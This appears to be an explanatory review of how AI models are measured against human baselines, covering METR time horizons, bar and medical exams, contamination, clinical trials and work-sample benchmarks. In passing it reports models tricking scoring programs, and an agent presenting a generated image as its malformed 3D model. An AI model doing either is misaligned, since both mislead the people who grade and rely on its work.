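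Human scores varied widely between tasks. When people sorted texts from the WikiCities dataset into groups, they scored 97.6, and their agreement with each other was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they sorted scientific papers, they scored 49.2, and their agreement was −0.001, about what chance would produce. The models scored higher than people on the papers. But if two competent people can't agree on which papers belong together, the official grouping is probably only one of several reasonable choices. A model can match it more closely than a person does by learning the habits of whoever wrote the labels.

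El Assadi and colleagues found that models scored outside the margin of error around the human score in 14 of 26 combinations of task and language, often where people disagreed with one another. Disagreement does not explain every win for the models, however. People agreed well when ordering English search results by relevance, but they scored 87.2, against 96.4 for the best model.

Only two people did each English task, and only one did each task in the other languages. All of them were men aged 20 to 35 who work in language technology. The one human annotator beat the best model by 95.0 to 77.5 on judging the sentiment of Arabic texts. This large gap reflects that annotator's ability more than the ability of Arabic speakers in general.

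### What researchers report about their human baselines

Readers can allow for a small or unusual human group only if the researchers describe it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 human baselines against a list of recommendations for designing, running and reporting such studies. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though developers often rely on them to call their models "super-human".

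*HumanVQA* audits image benchmarks and finds that reports often omit basic details. Of the 49 reports that give a human baseline, 28 omit the number of participants, and only one gives the screen resolution.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* would fix much of this for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It requires developers to describe the participants and to justify summarizing human results with any figure other than the average or the measure they use for the model. For example, a developer who compared a model's average with the best of ten experts would have to explain why. Developers who run no human test must also explain why.

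### The same questions under different conditions

*HumanVQA* also tests how much viewing conditions matter. Its 153 participants answered questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. In the hardest condition, they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Accuracy among the online participants was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people in the hardest condition, but only 6 beat those in the easiest.

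Few benchmark designers would show people a picture for only 80 milliseconds, so the full 14-point range exaggerates the problem. But even with unlimited viewing time, people who read the question before seeing the picture scored 5 points higher than those who read it only afterwards. The researchers recommend showing the question first because this is closest to how most people test models.

The number of answer options affected accuracy at least as much as the viewing time did. Most of the experiment offered two options per question. When the researchers restored the original two to five options for some questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26.

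Equipment sometimes limits people more than ability does. On V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large pictures, the published human score is almost 99%. The participants in *HumanVQA* scored at most 60.6%, but they saw pictures no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom. The two figures come from different samples and answer formats, but those differences alone can't easily explain a 38-point gap. Whether a model that scored 80% on V\* appears to outperform humans would therefore depend on which baseline is used.

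Familiarity with the setting also affects the human baseline. OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop software, has a human baseline of 72.4%, set by computer science students who had not used the programs before. A model that scores above 72.4% has therefore outperformed capable beginners. An office worker who uses the same software every day would presumably score higher than the students did.

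Pay affects how hard people try, but readers can rarely tell from published baselines by how much. Crowd workers often earn a fixed sum per task, which rewards speed. They scored 34.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That low score surely reflects mostly a lack of specialist knowledge, but some of it may reflect haste. *HumanVQA* used attention checks to guard against haste, and the researchers excluded one participant for clicking through the questions.

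In medicine, access to references and colleagues probably matters most. The physicians in the Microsoft-affiliated study of difficult diagnoses had neither, while the AI system was a group of models working together, so the study compared something like a panel with individual doctors. The result is still good evidence that the system can solve hard published cases.

The time allowed can reverse the result. On RE-Bench in 2024, the AI agents led at two hours, but the human experts had overtaken them by 32 hours. METR, the Berkeley research non-profit behind RE-Bench, has since included the benchmark's tasks in a larger project that measures difficulty by how long humans take to complete a task.

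### From human working times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually needs much less time.

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain what happens to the results. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR leaves out the failures and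 takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 3 and 4.5 hours and a fourth fails, the task counts as

$$(2 \times 3 \times 4.5)^{1/3} = 3 \text{ hours}$$

long. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

METR then runs each model on the tasks, usually six times per task, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model has tricked the scoring program. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the probability of success $p$ falls as the task length $t$ grows:

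$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines with each doubling of length. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

A hypothetical model with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.6$, with $t$ in hours, has a 50% time horizon of $2^5 = 32$ hours. It has a 77% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 128-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is about six and a half hours. A time horizon quoted for this model without the success rate could therefore mean most of a working week or less than a working day.

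METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date, as *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could get much more out of the model than a 50% success rate suggests.

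The contractors also start each task without knowing the code or having earlier conversations to draw on. METR therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their usual job. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't equal a day's work by someone who has been on the project for years.

In METR's original trend, covering 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks AI models could finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every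 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. The update also covers tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did worse than people.

Given these figures, the crossover on RE-Bench has probably moved well beyond 32 hours, if it still exists. This isn't certain because RE-Bench measured how good each side's solution was after a fixed time, while the time horizon is based on successes on tasks of different lengths.

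### How far errors in the human times could move the result

Human times are hardest to get for long tasks, which now matter most. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. Before the latest update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

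The uncertainty was already large by the spring. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the set had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. Results also became more sensitive to details of the calculation. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, its time horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

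At the end of November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.
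- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

Leaving failed attempts out of an estimate of how long a task takes people makes the task look shorter than it is, because someone who fails after eight hours would have needed more than eight hours to succeed. A model that completes the task then gets too little credit.

If errors of the same size affected the November figure, counting the failures would raise a 40-hour working week to between 51 and 59 hours. A systematic error could put the true value anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. That range, from two days of work to more than two weeks, matters a lot to a manager deciding what to hand to an AI agent. It matters less to someone forecasting AI progress, because an error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace shifts the date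 on which models reach any given task length by a little over four months.

The doubling time is stable because an error that scales every human time by the same factor also scales every model's time horizon by that factor, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length.

ErnestScribbler points out that the people who attempt METR's hardest tasks may be stronger than those who attempt the easy ones, which could distort the measured doubling time. Testing this would require more data from METR. For example, if the recorded time horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months, it has doubled five times, or once every four months. But if a typical professional would need 64 hours for the tasks that took the stronger people 32, the true horizon has doubled six times, or once every 3.3 months. METR's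 chart would then understate the pace of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is uneven in another way. Using 26 AI systems, they estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the chart don't always stand for equal gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

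METR's usual time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. It also doesn't compare that rate with people's, even though people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. By that measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% version over the same period. This comparison is closer to what most people mean by matching human experts, but its meaning depends heavily on why the contractors failed. Some may have given up on a long task because it was tedious or the pay wasn't worth it, in which case a model would get credit for persisting.

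## What do results on licensing and certification exams show?

A licensing exam has to cover a whole profession in a few days, about as long as METR's contractors may spend on a single task. It therefore tests only a small part of what a doctor or lawyer does. AI models now do very well on licensing exam questions. Whether a pass means as much for a model as for a person depends on why these exams are useful for judging people.

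### Why a short exam works for people

Licensing exams are meant to stop people from practising a profession without its basic knowledge. They test a sample of that knowledge with questions that are fairly cheap to mark, and leave out most practical skills, such as getting a nervous patient to describe symptoms properly. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article about language models in legal practice, notes that such skills are harder to measure with a standardised test on a computer.

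A pass is still evidence of practical skill, because the training that gives people the knowledge usually gives them the skill as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 medical graduates trained well and 200 trained badly. Of the well-trained graduates, 95% pass a written exam and 90% can take a good medical history. Of the others, 20% pass and 30% can take a good history. Within each group, those who pass are no better at taking histories than those who fail. There are 760 + 40 = 800 passes, and the share of these graduates who can take a good history is

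$$\frac{760 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.3}{800} = 0.87.$$

Among the 200 who fail, the share is only 42%. The exam sorts graduates by a skill that none of its questions test.

A language model can learn the same facts from text without meeting a patient, so the 87% doesn't apply to it. How well it takes histories has to be tested separately.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives other reasons to doubt that the American bar exam measures legal ability. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Those objections apply to human candidates too, but another applies only to models. People sit the exam without books, while a model has absorbed so much text in training that it is effectively taking an open-book exam.

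Exam scores can still be useful for comparing models. Models that do better on exams also tend to do better at other work, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one scale. A model that scores 90% on a medical exam is probably more useful to a doctor than one that scores 60%. But this pattern holds among models, so we can't use it to judge whether the 90% model is a better doctor than a person who scored 75%.

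### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical tasks that supply all the material needed. The maximum score is 400, and the most common pass mark is 270.

In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human test-takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice part. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Accounts give the score as 297 or 298, which Tech Brew (2024) describes as high enough to pass in every jurisdiction.

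The "top 10%" claim had much weaker support than the score. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez found a possible source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. They had looked up GPT-4's score in "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". A chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most February candidates are repeating the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. The Illinois chart for July puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

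Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average score was about 287.6, and by Martínez's estimate 31% of them scored below 270. If scores follow a normal distribution, these two figures imply a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 35.5. GPT-4's score of 298 is then

$$z = \frac{298 - 287.6}{35.5} \approx 0.29$$

standard deviations above the average, which is about the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, one removes the 31% who scored below 270:

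$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 0.45.$$

That is the 45th percentile, as in Martínez's tables, although the paper's abstract gives the 48th.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

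GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, so its rank falls from the top tenth to slightly below the middle only because the comparison group changes.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time candidates are the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Ranking 45th out of 100 among new lawyers is still close to typical. An experienced lawyer who hadn't revised for the exam might well score lower than these new lawyers without being worse at the job.

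VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion when an early version of the paper came out. Their multiple-choice result has held up. Martínez ran the questions 50 times and averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% in the original data, which counters the objection in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) that the researchers presented only GPT-4's best performances.

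The essay score is harder to trust. The graders were lawyers from the research team who did not report using an official rubric or having trained as bar exam graders. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The true score could be higher or lower. This uncertainty matters because the written half is closer to what lawyers do and is where GPT-4 looked weakest.

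The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4's score. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, the first score is at the 48th percentile on this part of the exam and the second is at the 82nd.

### Exam scores in 2026

In medicine, the leading models now miss very few exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports October tests of 15 language model configurations on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The configurations scored between 78.3% and 96.9%. A passing score is roughly 60%, so all 15 would have passed.

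Current frontier models would very likely pass the bar exam by a wide margin, since GPT-4 passed it in 2023 and they are far stronger. They would probably do as well on written exams in accountancy and finance, which also test a well-documented body of knowledge. We would learn little about these models from another pass. Mercor's test of accountants on month-end closing tasks was more informative, despite its flaws.

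It is unclear how models reach near-perfect scores on MedQA. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that might depend on a picture the models didn't get. The best configuration made only 40 mistakes in the whole test, so it must have answered at least 68 of those 108 correctly. The researchers did not check whether the pictures were necessary, so the text may have been enough. But MedQA has been public since 2021, and the model may have seen the questions before.

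### Have the models seen the questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants, in a model's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran three experiments to look for it in MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark that includes questions on law, medicine and accounting. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind today's best.

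They began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. A question counted as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results along with the exact correct answer. By this test 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, including four of the nine on professional accounting. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but they didn't measure this. They multiplied the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4:

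$$0.74 \times 0.138 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04.$$

In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, the indirect versions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. Someone who understood the law should be able to handle new wording, so a drop of this size suggests the models relied partly on familiar phrasing.

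These results are limited in several ways. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of 19.8 points is three or four questions per model. Indirect descriptions can also make questions harder for people, but no people took the rewritten test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, though a fault in the test set-up seems likelier. Their tables are also inconsistent. The results by subject average 66.0% on the original questions, which would make the overall drop 11.5 points instead of 7.

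The remaining experiment tested memory more directly. The researchers hid one wrong answer option and asked the model to restore it, and separately did the same with one long word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model recovered at least half of the option's wording or the exact word. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this standard. This almost certainly overestimates memorisation, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence of memorisation, although some wrong options are also easy to guess.

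The models had probably seen some of the questions, but these experiments give no good estimate of how much that raised their scores. This inflation hardly matters for whether the best models would pass a medical exam, since a model that scores 97% could lose 20 points and still pass. It matters far more for claims that a model beats experts by a few points.

### What happens without answer options

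Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a patient doesn't give a doctor four options to choose from. Researchers can test how much the options matter by presenting the same case with and without them.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people decide how urgently they need care. A study of the service by Ramaswamy and colleagues, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, prompted one such test. The study found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). All 64 responses were to variants of four cases. The model had to choose a letter from A to D and was not allowed to ask questions.

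In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first wrote their own version of one of those cases, an asthma attack, and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times when choosing a letter and 25 times when answering in its own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

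The pattern did not hold in a larger experiment, so it is weaker evidence against multiple-choice tests than it first appears. The researchers ran 60 cases from the original study through six models. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, without changing the facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Answers in the accepted range | Care not urgent enough, four emergency cases |
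|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Here the models did slightly worse in free text than when choosing a lettered answer. All the free-text failures on the emergency cases recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so the graders counted them as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Same-day care may be too slow for a bad asthma attack, so the failures can't be dismissed as a quirk of the scoring. But the failure rate on the same four cases tripled, from 17% to 50%, when the format changed, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how safe these models are.

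### From a model's knowledge to a patient's decision

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford, is the best-known test of whether LLMs' medical knowledge helps the public. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

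The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
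|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% is an estimate. In the study, controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had, and the estimate assumes that a third of model users named one. The 43% is the average for all participants, and the control group's result did not differ significantly from it. Access to a model therefore made people worse at identifying the condition and no better at deciding what to do.

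In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, often because people had left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than the models' suggestions.

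Other research also suggests that laypeople struggle to tell good medical advice from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some models' answers clearly better than others', while ten laypeople gave all the models similarly high ratings.

Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford lab, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the medical knowledge but people "struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for diagnoses better than those for courses of action. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so poor communication was only part of the problem there.

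Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam questions would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the passing standard, but their scores had almost no correlation with the success rates of the people using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The comparison covers only three models and ten scenarios, so most of the variation is between medical topics. It shows that a model's exam score on headaches is a poor guide to how well people with headaches will fare when they use it, but it doesn't show whether a model with much better exam scores would help people more overall.

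The study has other limits. The participants weren't ill, and they earned only £2.25 each. No doctors advised participants over text chat for comparison, so we don't know how much better doctors would have done. The models are also more than two years old. Newer ones know more and may be better at asking for missing information, but only another trial with real users could show how much this helps.

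### Trials in real care

A later study suggests that a model can get the necessary information from patients when it leads the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training, and instructions that took it through a consultation in stages. It chose questions to fill in missing information, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. AMIE then summarised the patient's account and invited corrections before suggesting any diagnosis.

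AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the final diagnosis was among the first three in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. Three evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE judged its diagnoses and treatment plans to be about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

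These are good results with real patients, but they don't establish that AMIE is as good as the clinicians. The clinicians had AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The clinic left out emergencies, mental health problems and known pregnancies. Failing to find a significant difference among 100 patients is also weak evidence that none exists. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version of the study published in October, the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the research.

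The largest trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya and measured what happened to them after their visits. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 103 officers a tool based on GPT-4o, which read their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes.

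Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Because failures were rare even without the tool, a very good tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

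The tool did better on other measures. When expert physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Some of that improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. But Agweyu and colleagues also cite a study of about 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics, in which a nearly identical tool led to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the reviewers attributed no serious harm to it.

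How much a tool like this helps depends on whether clinicians follow good advice and ignore bad advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the Kenyan trial, the physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but they thought only 28% of the officers' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were justified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 visits to clinics in Kenya, found harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their original notes.

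Doctors with more training face the same problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who assessed skin conditions with the help of a model, without knowing that some of its answers were wrong. They were more accurate overall with the model, but its mistakes misled them. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew the cases. A physician who always follows a model that accurate may still do better on average than one who works alone, but will also repeat all its mistakes.

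## How do models compare with professionals on samples of real work?

The Kenyan trial followed patients for two weeks after a clinic visit. In most professions, the effects of a piece of work are hard to trace that far, so researchers collect samples of the work, have models do the same tasks, and grade the results.

Results vary greatly, even between benchmarks meant to represent economically valuable work. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drawn level with industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the same model matched the professional's work only 2.5% of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety.

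### Which jobs belong in the sample?

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer according to GPT-4o. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

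Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

Wages determined which occupations were included, but a small occupation affects the score as much as a large one because each supplies about 30 tasks, or five in the 220-task subset that the researchers used for grading. The score therefore doesn't estimate what share of the $3 trillion a model could earn.

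A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. When the benchmark launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, and graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. When they preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions.

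Current models are much stronger than GPT-5.2, so they very likely win more of these comparisons than they lose. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives the win rate both with and without ties. Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark has no upper limit because they could replace the human work with a strong model's work. The benchmark would then still be useful for ranking models, but its score would no longer compare them with people.

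Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, is also meant to cover the whole economy. It has more than 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). In June 2026 the best set-up, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 26.2% of them, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). Clauday reports a pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier, while The College Fix reports 0%. The two accounts may cover different models or versions of the benchmark, since it is designed to keep growing. OpenAI has since listed the benchmark among those on which GPT-6 Astra has the best result so far.

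The benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including cybersecurity, law and materials science, and leaves out much of the economy. Kan and colleagues chose this narrow scope because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn back their high cost. In a later post, they add that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

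Leaving such tasks out also lowers the scores. If a task isn't worth giving to an expensive model, that is often because a cheaper one already does it well enough.

Fourteen specialist data companies helped write the 206 GDPx tasks. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

Some of the remaining failures on the main leaderboard are refusals, because safety filters stop the leading models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one gives none. The main leaderboard suits a company that needs a security test, since a refusal leaves it without one. Leaving the refusals out makes more sense when comparing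 a model's ability with a specialist's.

### Projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from the freelance market. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A typical project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports.

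Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8% (38 projects). Newer models would probably do better.

Better models account for only part of this rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the set-up. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, sending work back for revision until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

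One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show it. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

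An automated grader is likely to make that mistake, since it has to operate the same professional software that the agents struggle with. The Center built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The grader then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the score from human graders. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it can't be used to measure how often a client would accept the work.

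The models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancer longer, so a time horizon is a poor measure of their ability on this kind of work. They still can't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

### Executive decisions, rewritten until a model failed

For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 European business experts to write questions that state a goal without listing any steps, so that the difficulty lies in the judgement. The experts based their 413 questions on cases they had worked on, and each expert also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover.

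Before a question could enter the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fairly weak model, answered it five times. If its answers covered more than 60% of the checklist on average, the expert had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question.

Two experts then graded each answer from six stronger models without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on qualities such as reasoning and communication. Fable 5 did best of the models, solving 56.9%. The human answers, which exist for only 33 of the questions, solved 92.4%.

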